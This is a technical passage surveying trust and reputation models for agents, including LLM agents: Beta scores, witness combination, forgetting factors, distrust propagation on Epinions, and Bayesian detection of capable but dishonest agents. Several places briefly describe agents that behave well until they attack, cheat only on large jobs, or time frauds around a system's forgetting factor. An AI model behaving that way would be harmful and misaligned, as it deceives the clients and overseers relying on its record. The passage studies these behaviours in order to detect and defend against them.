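Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, measure certainty by how far the evidence has moved a buyer away from knowing nothing. They start from the beta curve $f(p)$, scaled so that the area under it is 1. For a newcomer, the curve is a flat line at height 1. Evidence raises the curve above this line for some values of $p$ and lowers it for others. Certainty is half the area between the curve and the line:

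$$c = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |f(p)-1|\,dp$$

The factor of one half corrects for the integral counting every change twice, since whatever area the curve gains above the line, it loses below. Certainty is 0 for a newcomer and approaches 1 as the curve narrows to a spike.

After one good outcome the curve is $f(p) = 2p$, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. This line and the flat line enclose two triangles, each with an area of 0.25, so the certainty is 0.25. If the next job goes badly, the curve becomes $6p(1-p)$, a low hump in the middle. Certainty drops to about 0.19, even though there is twice as much evidence, because the two outcomes conflict.

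The table compares this measure with the certainty in subjective logic, which is $1-u$.

| Good | Bad | Beta score | $1-u$ | Wang and Singh's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

(Wang and Singh print 0.46 for five of each and 0.70 for fifty of each, but their formula gives the values in the table.)

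More evidence always raises certainty if the proportion of good outcomes stays the same, because it narrows the curve. Conflict among a fixed number of outcomes lowers certainty because it widens the curve. Ten good outcomes and no bad ones concentrate the curve near 1, so $p$ very probably lies between 0.72 and 1. With five of each, the curve is centered on 0.5, and $p$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.77. Ten unanimous outcomes therefore give nearly as much certainty as a hundred that are evenly split.

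In Wang and Singh's model, new evidence can reduce certainty when it conflicts with earlier evidence. After ten bad outcomes, certainty about an agent is 0.72, and if its next ten jobs go well, certainty falls to 0.56. In subjective logic, it would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. Wang and Singh consider this rise a fault, because conflicting evidence should lower a buyer's confidence.

But their measure mixes two causes of doubt, missing evidence and conflicting evidence. Four good outcomes give a certainty of 0.54, and ten good and ten bad outcomes give 0.56, although the buyer needs more evidence in the first case and already has a fair amount in the second. Jøsang and colleagues keep uncertainty as a measure of missing evidence and add a separate measure of conflict, which they call dissonance. When outcomes are only good or bad, dissonance is twice the smaller of $b$ and $d$. The agent with four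 good outcomes has an uncertainty of 0.33 and no dissonance, while the agent with ten of each has an uncertainty of 0.09 and a dissonance of 0.91. Uncertainty and dissonance are more useful than certainty to a buyer deciding whether to look for more witnesses.

Wang and Singh also tested their measure on real ratings of five Amazon sellers of a film soundtrack, using each seller's earlier ratings to predict the next one. Their method had the smallest average error for all five sellers, followed by Amazon's plain average and then Jøsang's method. For one seller the errors were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.56, respectively. However, they used the belief $b$ as the prediction, which put Jøsang's method at a disadvantage because subjective logic would use $b + a\,u$. All five sellers also had high ratings, so the test is weak evidence of how well any of the methods would detect a dishonest seller.

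### Mixed outcomes and contradictory witnesses

A client that has had ten good and ten bad outcomes from the same agent knows that the agent's work varies, but not why. The agent may be unreliable, its conduct may have changed, it may be good at only some kinds of work, or it may cheat only when there is enough to gain. The dates, types and prices of the jobs can help the client tell these cases apart.

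Some systems keep a separate record for each type of work. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an agent with a good record in coding starts with a neutral record when it first answers a medical question. Separating the records removes conflict that comes only from mixing different tasks, and stops an agent from using its reputation in one field to gain influence in another. The drawback is that each record contains less evidence.

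Now suppose that one witness reports ten good outcomes and another reports ten bad ones. The totals are again ten and ten, but the explanation is probably different. If both witnesses were honest and every job had the same chance of going well, the chance that one witness would see all ten good outcomes and the other all ten bad ones would be about 1 in 92,000. One witness may be lying, the witnesses may have different standards, or the agent may treat them differently, as Q did when it served one peer well and cheated another. Jøsang and colleagues list observation errors, deliberate deception and real changes in the situation as possible sources of conflict.

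A system that stores only the totals can't distinguish this case from that of a single client with mixed results. To do so, it would have to store each witness's counts separately. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent three Beta records about a partner: one for its own experience, one for the partner's credibility as a witness, and one for the combined reputation.

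#### Combining witnesses who disagree

Yu and Singh combine witnesses' beliefs with Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights they assign. Suppose one witness has a belief of 0.8 that a provider is trustworthy, another has a belief of 0.9, and both leave the rest undecided. The combined result is undecided only where both witnesses are, which has a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the combined belief that the provider is trustworthy is 0.98.

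If the second witness instead has a disbelief of 0.9, the products are as follows:

| First witness | Second witness | Product | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (0.8) | Undecided (0.1) | 0.08 | Trustworthy |
| Undecided (0.2) | Untrustworthy (0.9) | 0.18 | Untrustworthy |
| Undecided (0.2) | Undecided (0.1) | 0.02 | Neither |
| Trustworthy (0.8) | Untrustworthy (0.9) | 0.72 | Contradiction |

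Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the other products to sum to 1. The result is a belief of 0.29, a disbelief of 0.64 and an uncertainty of 0.07. The witnesses' uncertainties were 0.2 and 0.1, so combining their conflicting opinions has produced one that looks more certain than either. A buyer who saw only the result would not know that the witnesses had flatly contradicted each other.

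Wang and Singh recall a well-known example of the same problem. One doctor thinks a patient probably has meningitis and another thinks it is probably concussion, but each gives a brain tumour a 20% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule raises the chance of a tumour to over 70%, mainly because it is the only specific diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

Their own method turns opinions back into counts before combining them. In their example, Jon asks two witnesses about a provider. Alice reports eight good and two bad outcomes, and Bob reports one good and four bad. Jon's trust is 0.2 in Alice and 0.9 in Bob. He multiplies the belief and disbelief in each report by his trust in the witness and adds the remainder to the uncertainty. Then he works out how many outcomes would produce an opinion that uncertain.

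| Witness | Report (good, bad) | Jon's trust | Discounted counts (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8, 2 | 0.2 | 0.43, 0.11 |
| Bob | 1, 4 | 0.9 | 0.78, 3.13 |
| Total | 9, 6 | | 1.21, 3.24 |

The proportion of good outcomes falls from 60% to 27%. Discounting reduces the weight of Alice's report but keeps its four-to-one ratio of good to bad, so it never turns praise into evidence of bad conduct. The accuracy of the result depends on Jon's judgement of the witnesses, which discounting doesn't supply.

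### How long should a bad outcome count?

The plain Beta score assumes that an agent's probability of doing good work never changes. If it can change, recent outcomes are better evidence than old ones. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor $\phi$, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome:

$$r \leftarrow \phi\, r + r_{\text{new}}, \qquad s \leftarrow \phi\, s + s_{\text{new}}$$

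ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give an example in which a bad outcome follows five good ones. Without forgetting, the bad outcome lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the five good outcomes count as only 1.94, so the score is already 0.75 before the bad one. The bad outcome halves their weight again and lowers the score to just under 0.5.

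Forgetting also limits how much evidence a record can hold. The two counts can't add up to more than $1/(1-\phi)$, which is ten outcomes for a factor of 0.9. With that factor, P's 40 good outcomes would give it a score of 0.92, about the same as ten good outcomes would give without forgetting. Jøsang and Ismail simulated an agent with 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. The last column below shows how many bad reports it takes to bring the score down to 0.5 or less.

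| Forgetting factor | Most evidence held | Highest possible score | Bad reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | approaches 1 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 outcomes | 0.92 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 outcomes | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 outcomes | 0.75 | 1 |

Strong forgetting quickly exposes an agent that turns bad, but it also lets a cheat recover quickly. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an agent with 25 bad reports needs only seven good ones to bring its score back above 0.5.

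ElSalamouny and colleagues worked out when forgetting improves predictions. They modelled an agent that switches at random between four states, in which it does good work 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. Forgetting helps when the agent usually stays in the same state but occasionally switches. If the agent never switches, forgetting only discards useful evidence. If it switches more often than not, its long-run average is a better guide to what it will do next than its recent conduct. Even when forgetting helps, the error depends heavily on the forgetting factor, and there is no established way to choose it. A dishonest agent is harder to deal with than one that switches at random, because it can find out the factor and time its frauds accordingly.

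#### Forgetting by jobs or by days

If old outcomes fade with each new report, an agent can reduce the weight of a fraud by doing many small, honest jobs. If each report multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.9, a fraud loses 90% of its weight after 22 more jobs, which a program might finish in minutes. If outcomes fade with time instead, as in FIRE, the agent can't speed up the process, but it can still wait for the fraud to fade.

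How much an agent with a bad record gains by waiting depends on what the system lets fade. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the score itself moves half the remaining distance towards 0.5 every 30 days. An agent that had failed every job and then stopped working would rise from 0 to 0.25 after a month and to 0.44 after three, which is most of a newcomer's score, without changing its name.

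*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, avoids this by shrinking the good and bad counts together, including the imaginary outcomes that each agent starts with. An inactive agent keeps its score, but the score rests on less and less evidence. S would stay at 0.03 however long it waited. Good work would still raise its score, and would raise it faster after a long absence. If its counts had shrunk to a quarter, one good job would raise its score to 0.14, compared with 0.06 if they hadn't shrunk.

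### Scores that fall faster than they rise

Some designers want a bad outcome to count for more than a good one. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against AI agents that behave well until they attack, weights the evidence so that trust grows slowly and a single confirmed attack can destroy it.

A simple way to do this is to count each bad outcome $k$ times:

$$\frac{r+1}{r+ks+2}$$

If P cheats once, its ordinary score falls from 0.98 to 0.95, and it needs 41 good jobs to recover. With $k=5$, its score falls to 0.87, and it needs 205. This makes it much harder to cheat and then repair the damage.

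If one fraud costs a client as much as five good jobs earn, a weight of $k=5$ puts the score above 0.5 exactly when the agent has brought its clients more gains than losses. But the score no longer estimates the probability of a good outcome. An honest agent that fails by accident on 5% of its jobs would settle at about 0.79 instead of 0.95. A buyer could get similar protection by keeping the ordinary score and hiring only agents above 0.83, where the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. That seems better when buyers have different amounts at stake, because each can set its own threshold for the same score.

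#### Forgiving accidents

A count of bad outcomes doesn't record why they happened. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) notes that an honest AI agent may fail because it invents a fact or lacks part of the context, and distinguishes such agents from those that set out to cause disruption.

Careful definitions can keep some harmless events from counting as bad outcomes. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), AI agents negotiate with each other and count their counterparts' good and bad acts. Refusing an offer or holding firm does not count as bad by itself. *Deliberative Curation*, by contrast, records a bad outcome when an agent votes against the final decision, so an agent that is right when the majority is wrong loses reputation.

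A system has to decide how many of the remaining failures to tolerate. An honest agent that fails by accident on 2% of its jobs has a 70% chance of failing at least once in 60 jobs, so a rule that excludes agents after one failure would exclude most such agents. If the rule allows three failures, it would exclude only about 3% of them. But an agent that deliberately cheats on 5% of its jobs, and does the rest well, would also pass about 65% of the time.

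A longer record separates honest agents from cheats much better. Over 600 jobs, a limit of 20 failures would exclude about 1% of the honest agents and let through about 3% of the cheats. This is a strong argument against discounting old outcomes quickly, because a record that holds the equivalent of ten outcomes can't distinguish an accident rate of 2% from a cheating rate of 5%. A system could keep two scores, one based on recent jobs to catch sudden changes and one based on a long history to catch occasional fraud.

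## How does distrust spread through a network of agents?

A buyer that knows nothing about an agent can rely on the opinions of agents it trusts, as in EigenTrust. The usual rule, given in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), is to multiply the trust values along the chain of agents that connects the two. If agent $i$ trusts $j$ at 0.9 and $j$ trusts $k$ at 0.8, $i$'s trust in $k$ is 0.72.

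Multiplying the ratings still makes sense if only the last link is negative. When $i$ trusts $j$ at 0.9 and $j$ rates $k$ at −0.8, the product is −0.72, a reasonable warning. The rule becomes unreliable when $i$ distrusts $j$. If the two ratings are −0.9 and −0.8, the product is +0.72, so $i$ would trust $k$ as much as if a trusted agent had recommended it.

*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways to interpret a chain in which $i$ distrusts $j$ and $j$ distrusts $k$. In the multiplicative reading, $j$'s values may be so opposed to $i$'s that anyone $j$ distrusts is likely to be $i$'s ally. In the additive reading, $i$ may think $j$ has poor judgement and $j$ may think the same of $k$, in which case $k$'s judgement is probably even worse than $j$'s.

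How $i$ should treat $j$'s opinions depends on why $i$ distrusts $j$. *A novel approach to propagating distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-serving people such as spammers, careless people with loud opinions, and polar opposites such as supporters of a rival party. Reversing someone's opinions makes sense only for polar opposites. A careless person's opinions are mostly noise, and a spammer who knew that buyers reversed its opinions could condemn whatever it wanted to promote.

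### Why negative values cause trouble

The random moves of EigenTrust's imaginary wanderer form a Markov chain. The probability of a move can't be negative, so EigenTrust first sets negative trust values to zero.

Adding a constant to every rating removes the negative values, but it also gives every stranger some trust. If ratings run from −1 to 1, adding 1 turns distrust into 0 and "no opinion" into 1. A single rating of −10 would require adding 10 to every rating, which would give a trusted agent 11 and a stranger 10.

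Negative values can also stop the scores from settling. A matrix without negative entries always has a real principal eigenvector with no negative entries, which can serve as a list of scores. With negative entries, the principal eigenvector may not be real. Suppose $i$ trusts $j$, but $j$ distrusts $i$. Each row below lists one agent's opinions of $i$ and $j$, and each multiplication by $M$ passes the opinions one step further.

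$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In $M^2$ both agents distrust themselves. In $M^3$ agent $i$ distrusts $j$, the opposite of its stated opinion. $M^5$ equals $M$, so the cycle repeats. The eigenvalues of $M$ are $\pm\sqrt{-1}$, so it has no real eigenvector. Guha and colleagues point out that any loop of opinions whose signs have a negative product leads its members to distrust themselves.

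### Three schemes for passing opinions along

Guha and colleagues wanted to predict what each user would think of each other user, rather than give everyone a single global score. They put all the trust ratings in a matrix $T$ and all the distrust ratings in a matrix $D$, with entries between 0 and 1. A belief matrix $B$ is either $T$ or $T-D$. Opinions can move through it in four ways:

| Step | Matrix | Reasoning |
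|---|---|---|
| Direct | $B$ | $i$ trusts $j$, who trusts $k$, so $i$ may trust $k$ |
| Co-citation | $B^TB$ | Someone who trusts the same person as $i$ also trusts $k$, so $i$ may trust $k$ |
| Transpose | $B^T$ | $k$ trusts $i$, so $i$ may trust $k$ |
| Coupling | $BB^T$ | $i$ trusts $j$, and $j$ and $k$ trust the same people, so $i$ may trust $k$ |

A weighted sum of these matrices, $C$, describes one step of propagation. The three schemes differ in where distrust enters.

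| Scheme | $B$ | Result after $n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only | $T$ | $C^n$ |
| One-step distrust | $T$ | $C^n(T-D)$ |
| Propagated distrust | $T-D$ | $C^n$ |

In the one-step scheme, only trust travels through the network, and the agents it reaches then contribute both their trust and their distrust. In the propagated distrust scheme, distrust travels as far as trust, and the scheme multiplies the signs along each path.

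Take four agents and use only direct steps. Agent $i$ trusts $j$, $j$ distrusts $k$, and $k$ has an opinion of $l$. All ratings are at full strength. Under one-step distrust, $i$'s view of $k$ is

$$T_{ij}(T-D)_{jk} = 1\times(-1) = -1$$

No trust reaches $k$, so $k$'s opinion of $l$ doesn't count. Under propagated distrust, if $k$ distrusts $l$, then $i$'s view of $l$ is $1\times(-1)\times(-1)=+1$.

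| Scheme | $i$'s view of $k$ | View of $l$ if $k$ trusts $l$ | View of $l$ if $k$ distrusts $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step distrust | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Propagated distrust | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A trust-only system misses the warning about $k$. Propagated distrust passes on the warning, but it also lets $k$ hurt a rival by praising it and help an accomplice by condemning it.

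All three schemes multiply values. For the additive reading, Guha and colleagues suggest replacing each nonzero rating $m$ with $e^m$. A rating of −1 becomes 0.37, and a chain of two such ratings gives 0.14, so distrust deepens along the chain. But the replaced ratings are all positive, so many distrust ratings can add up to a higher score than one trust rating gives. If $i$ trusts eight agents that all distrust $k$, then $k$ scores $8\times e\times e^{-1}=8$, while an agent that just one of the eight trusts scores $e^2$, or about 7.4. Guha and colleagues did not include this version in their experiments.

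### The test on Epinions

Epinions was a product review website that paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews. This led to many attempts to manipulate the system, and about six months after its launch the site let users mark others as distrusted. Guha and colleagues obtained a network of 131,829 users and 841,372 links, 85% of which expressed trust.

They compared 81 schemes, combining the three treatments of distrust with three choices each for the type of step, the way of combining steps, and the rule for turning a score into a yes or no. They hid 3,250 randomly chosen links, one at a time, and had every scheme predict whether the hidden link was trust or distrust. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only 15% of the time, so they also reported errors on a subset of 996 links, half trust and half distrust.

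The best scheme used one-step distrust, combined all four types of step, and took the result after 20 steps. The table compares it with the other treatments of distrust in the same setting.

| Method | Error on all 3,250 links | Error on the 996 balanced links |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "trust" | 15% | 50% |
| Trust only | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| One-step distrust | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Propagated distrust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

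The gain from one-step distrust is about 33 links out of 996. Luck may account for part of the winner's lead, since it was the best of 81 schemes tested on the same links. But one-step distrust also did better than trust alone in all nine settings that used the result after 20 steps, so the improvement is probably real.

The comparison understates the value of collecting distrust, because the trust-only scheme in the table still uses $i$'s own distrust ratings. To turn a score into a prediction of trust or distrust, it sorts the people $i$ has already rated by their scores, finds where the new person would fall, and predicts the rating $i$ gave to most of the people nearby. With a simpler rule that applies the same cutoff for everyone, trust only had a 50% error on the balanced links, no better than always guessing "trust". One-step distrust had an error of 25.3% under that rule.

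#### Settings where distrust hurt

Distrust did not always help. The next table shows errors on the balanced links in four other settings, all with the majority rule. "Discounted sum" means the scheme added the results of steps 1 to 20, giving later steps less weight. A smaller factor reduces the weight of later steps more steeply.

| Setting | Trust only | One-step distrust | Propagated distrust |
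|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steps, result after 20 steps | 17.5% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Direct steps, discounted sum (0.5) | 16.3% | 20.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct steps, discounted sum (0.9) | 15.2% | 17.1% | 22.7% |
| All four types, discounted sum (0.5) | 15.9% | 19.0% | 16.2% |

The last row contradicts Guha and colleagues' statement that distrust hurt only when they used direct steps alone. Propagated distrust did worst when they used direct steps, took the result after 20 steps and applied a simple cutoff. It was then wrong on 36.5% of all links with the same cutoff for everyone and on 36.8% with a separate cutoff for each user, more than twice as often as always guessing "trust". A likely reason is that the sign of a 20-link chain depends on whether it contains an even or odd number of distrust links, which has little to do with whether the last person deserves trust.

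Long chains were also mostly unnecessary, since most of the hidden pairs were only two links apart.

### Is the enemy of an enemy a friend?

The Epinions data can also show which reading of double distrust fits better. Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010), in *Signed Networks in Social Media*, examined cases where $i$ had rated $j$, $j$ had rated $k$, and $i$ then rated $k$.

| $i$'s view of $j$ | $j$'s view of $k$ | How often $i$ trusted $k$ |
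|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | 97% |
| Trust | Distrust | 54% |
| Distrust | Trust | 30% |
| Distrust | Distrust | 23% |

Users were least likely to trust someone distrusted by a person they themselves distrusted (the last row), so the enemy of an enemy was not generally a friend. Part of the reason is that people who distrust one user tend to distrust others too. Compared with their own usual rate, users were slightly more likely to trust someone a distrusted person trusted, and slightly less likely to trust someone a distrusted person distrusted. So $i$ still tended to agree slightly with $j$'s opinion of others, even though $i$ distrusted $j$.

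Leskovec and colleagues explain this with a theory of status, in which trusting someone means ranking them above oneself and distrusting them means ranking them below. If $i$ ranks $j$ below itself and $j$ ranks $k$ below itself, then $k$ is even further below $i$. The theory fits a review site, where distrust often means that someone writes poor reviews. It may not fit a market where distrust means that an agent cheats, because a cheat has reasons to lie about its rivals and accomplices.

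The proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" works better when $i$ and $k$ both distrust $j$ than when $i$ distrusts $j$ and $j$ distrusts $k$. In the first case, $i$ trusted $k$ 63% of the time, well above the usual rate. A model that ignores the direction of the links treats the two cases as the same.

*Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) reports the same pattern on other sites. Its statistical model predicted a hidden link from the links around it. A chain of two distrust links counted against trust on Epinions, on the technology site Slashdot, and in votes to choose Wikipedia administrators. On Epinions and Wikipedia, it counted more heavily than distrust from a trusted person, as the additive reading would suggest, but on Slashdot it counted less.

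Their model used only the immediate neighbourhood of each link and had an error of 6.6% on a balanced set of Epinions links, compared with 14.7% for the best scheme from 2004. The results aren't directly comparable, because the newer test covered only pairs of users with at least 25 neighbours in common, which gave the model much more evidence to use.

#### How balanced are real networks?

The proverb is part of structural balance theory, which dates from 1940s social psychology. The theory predicts that the signs of the three relationships in a triangle of people multiply to a positive number. Three friends are therefore balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) reported that 92% of Epinions triangles were balanced and that 95% fitted status theory.

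These figures provide little evidence about distrust, because most of the triangles contain none. In the counts by Leskovec and colleagues, 87% of the triangles consisted entirely of trust links. Only about 55% of the triangles with at least one distrust link were balanced.

Recent work supports this caution. *Polarity-Asymmetric Structural Calibration for Link Sign Prediction* (Gao, Song and Liu, 2026) found that when two sides of an Epinions triangle were distrust, the third was trust in 69.7% of cases. About 85% of all links are trust, so this result does not favour the proverb. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that the evidence for balance is strongest in groups of three and weakest for whole networks, and that the result depends on how researchers measure balance and what they compare it with.

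Newer prediction methods therefore learn how much to rely on such patterns. Many use graph neural networks, which learn about each member of a network from its neighbours. These normally assume that neighbours are similar, and a distrust link violates that assumption, as Sung, Jee and Lee (2026) explain in *A Scalable Inter-edge Correlation Modeling in CopulaGNN for Link Sign Prediction*. Their method instead learns how links are correlated. It was about as accurate as the best existing methods and trained much faster. Gao and colleagues estimate separately for each link how far to rely on the usual patterns. Their method had the best average score on five networks when trust and distrust links counted equally. Equal weighting matters because a method can otherwise look accurate while missing most of the distrust.

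All of these tests measure whether a method can predict one user's opinion of another. But a buyer wants to know whether an agent will cheat, and even a widely shared opinion of that agent may be wrong.

### Ignoring what distrusted agents report

Under one-step distrust, an agent's opinions have no effect if no trust reaches it. But if $i$ distrusts $k$ and an agent that $i$ trusts gives trust to $k$, trust still flows through $k$ to others. Suppose $i$ gives $j$ a weight of 0.4 and $k$ a weight of −0.6. Agent $j$ gives all its trust to $k$, and $k$ gives all its trust to $l$. Under one-step distrust with direct steps, $l$ receives $0.4\times1\times1=0.4$, even though the only path to $l$ runs through $k$, which $i$ strongly distrusts.

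Borgs and colleagues fix this by subtracting distrust before an agent can pass anything on. The agent seeking advice has a trust score of 1, and every other agent $u$ has

$$t_u=\max\left(0,\ \sum_v t_v w_{vu}\right)$$

where $w_{vu}$ is the weight that $v$ gives to $u$, negative for distrust. The sizes of the weights that each agent gives out can add up to at most 1. In the example, $k$ gets $\max(0,\ 0.4-0.6)=0$, so $l$ gets nothing from $k$ either.

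This formula also clips negative values to zero, but only after adding up everyone's opinions, whereas EigenTrust clips each peer's opinion separately. A trusted agent's warning can therefore offset the trust that others place in the accused agent. An agent with a score of zero can't recommend an accomplice or damage a rival. An agent that $i$ trusts could still make false accusations, but each could remove no more trust than the accuser's own score.

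Borgs and colleagues proved that their method is the only one that satisfies six conditions they consider reasonable. One condition is that an agent should have no influence unless a chain of trust leads to it from the agent seeking advice. They accept that the method wastes useful information from polar opposites. They support the method with these proofs and small examples, which don't show how well it would have worked on Epinions.

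#### Trust and distrust in the same agent

Subtracting distrust from trust hides the difference between mixed feelings and a lack of opinion. Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026), in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, keep them apart by giving each link a trust value $\tau$ and a distrust value $\delta$, both between 0 and 1. They then calculate

$$\text{net trust}=\tau-\delta,\qquad \text{contradiction}=\tau+\delta-1$$

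An agent with $\tau=0.9$ and $\delta=0.8$ has a net trust of 0.1, and so does one with $\tau=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$. The contradiction is 0.7 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so a buyer can use it to tell strong mixed feelings from near-indifference.

In the simulations, a neighbour influences an agent's beliefs only if the agent's net trust in that neighbour is high enough and the contradiction between its trust and distrust is low enough. Distrust therefore blocks a neighbour's influence instead of reversing it. Whether the whole network reached agreement or split into groups depended heavily on how trust and distrust were correlated, because the correlation determined how many neighbours passed both tests. The links were randomly generated, so the simulations can't show how often real agents both trust and distrust the same neighbour.

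### Why complaints are not praise in reverse

In *Reputation Systems*, Tennenholtz (2012) proposes three rules that any method of ranking agents by their praise for each other should satisfy. Generality requires the method to produce a ranking for every possible network. Transitivity requires an agent with stronger supporters to rank higher. Weak monotonicity requires that if one agent outranks another without having stronger supporters overall, at least one of its supporters outranks one of the other agent's supporters.

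No method can satisfy all three rules. Suppose $a$ praises $b$, $b$ praises $c$, and both $c$ and $d$ praise $a$. The order $a, b, c, d$ satisfies transitivity but breaks weak monotonicity, because it puts $a$ above $c$ even though both of $a$'s supporters rank below $b$, the only supporter of $c$. Every other order also breaks one of the rules.

Any two of the rules are compatible. Tennenholtz shows how to drop weak monotonicity by ranking agents by their number of supporters and using the supporters' ranks only to break ties. A party with many Sybil identities could therefore push an agent up the ranking.

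For complaints, transitivity means that an agent ranks lower if the agents complaining about it are more reliable. The same impossibility holds for systems that use only complaints and for systems that use both complaints and praise. But ranking by complaints is not simply the reverse of ranking by praise. Suppose $a$ has an opinion of $b$, and $b$ has an opinion of $c$.

| Type of opinion | Ranking, best first |
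|---|---|
| Praise | $c, b, a$ |
| Complaint | $a, c, b$ |

When $a$ complains about $b$ and $b$ complains about $c$, the ranking is $a, c, b$. Nobody has complained about $a$, so its complaint is credible and puts $b$ last. The complaint against $c$ then carries less weight because it comes from $b$. A complaint makes the recipient's own complaints less believable, whereas praise makes the recipient's own praise more valuable. A system therefore can't handle complaints by reversing the ranking from a method for praise, which would give $a, b, c$.

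Under these rules, $b$'s complaint counts against $c$ less than a reliable agent's would, but it does not clear $c$. This differs from both the multiplicative and the additive readings of double distrust.

Tennenholtz takes the reports as given, but agents may lie to help friends or hurt enemies. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies a planner choosing one deserving agent from a group whose members all know who is deserving. If the planner knows which agents are neutral towards each other, it can use only the reports of neutral agents. When every pair of agents has a third agent who is neutral towards both, this guarantees that no agent gains by lying and that the planner chooses a deserving agent if there is one. If the planner doesn't know who the agents' friends and enemies are, no method can guarantee both.

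## How do models represent an agent that is capable but dishonest?

Trusting an agent with a job means expecting it to be both able to do the work and honest in doing it. A single score combines these two expectations. A Beta score of 0.66 could belong to an agent that does its best but fails one time in three, or to one that could always succeed but chooses to cheat a third of its clients. Easier jobs or clearer instructions may help the first agent, but they won't make the second honest. The dishonest agent may also lie about other agents, so a buyer has reason to doubt its reports about them as well as its work.

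### Ability and honesty

Research on trust between people separates ability from honesty. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, published by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, divides trustworthiness into three parts, and someone can have any one of them without the others. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform well in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far they want to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

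Benevolence is specific to a relationship, so an agent that looks after its regular clients and cheats strangers may seem benevolent to the regulars while having no integrity. Reports from the regulars alone are a poor guide to how the agent treats anyone else.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone brought a similar distinction to software agents in 1998. They describe trust as a set of beliefs, including that the other agent is competent to do the task and that it is willing to. Suppose a buyer treats the strength of each of these two beliefs as a probability and multiplies them. An agent with competence of 0.95 and willingness of 0.5 gets 0.475, the same as an agent with those values swapped. The product is enough to decide whether to hire an agent once, but it doesn't show whether the problem is competence or willingness.

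Yu and Singh point out in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* that this account is difficult to apply in practice because an agent can rarely observe another agent's mental state. They therefore work from conduct alone, and treat the beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone describe as the motivation for their methods. Conduct can reveal dishonesty only if somebody is able to notice it, and the type of deception determines who can.

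| What the capable agent does | What its clients usually see | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Works well but reports falsely on other agents | Good outcomes | Buyers who later deal with the agents it reported on |
| Works well on small jobs and cheats on large ones | Good outcomes, until a large job | The client of the large job |
| Delivers a good result but lies about how it got it | Good outcomes | Someone who inspects the work itself |

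### An example with three types of agent

Cheating on large jobs is the easiest of these to model because it eventually produces a bad outcome. Suppose a buyer believes there are three types of agent and knows how often each type succeeds.

| Type | Share of agents | Success on small jobs | Success on large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and capable | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Honest and less capable | 30% | 60% | 60% |
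| Capable but dishonest | 10% | 95% | 10% |

To judge an agent, the buyer applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's share by the probability that this type would produce the agent's record, then scales the results to add up to 1:

$$P(\text{type}\mid\text{record}) \propto P(\text{type}) \times P(\text{record}\mid\text{type})$$

An agent that completes 20 small jobs without a failure is almost certainly not the less capable type, which would do so with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. Each of the two capable types would do so with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the 20 successes leave the odds between them unchanged at 6 to 1.

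The agent then takes a large job and fails. A dishonest agent fails large jobs 90% of the time and an honest, capable one 5% of the time, so the failure multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 18, from 1:6 to 3:1. The table shows these odds and what they would have been after two other outcomes.

| Record | Honest and capable | Less capable | Dishonest | Chance that the next large job goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
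| No jobs | 60% | 30% | 10% | 76% |
| 20 small successes | 86% | under 0.1% | 14% | 83% |
| The same, then a small failure | 86% | under 0.1% | 14% | 83% |
| The same, then a large failure | 25% | under 0.1% | 75% | 31% |
| The same, then a large success | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% | 94% |

A small failure doesn't change the odds of dishonesty, because both capable types fail small jobs equally often. After the large failure, the buyer could still expect the agent to succeed at small jobs 95% of the time. A plain Beta score doesn't distinguish between small and large jobs. With 20 good outcomes and one bad one, it is 0.91, which is too low for small jobs and far too high for large ones.

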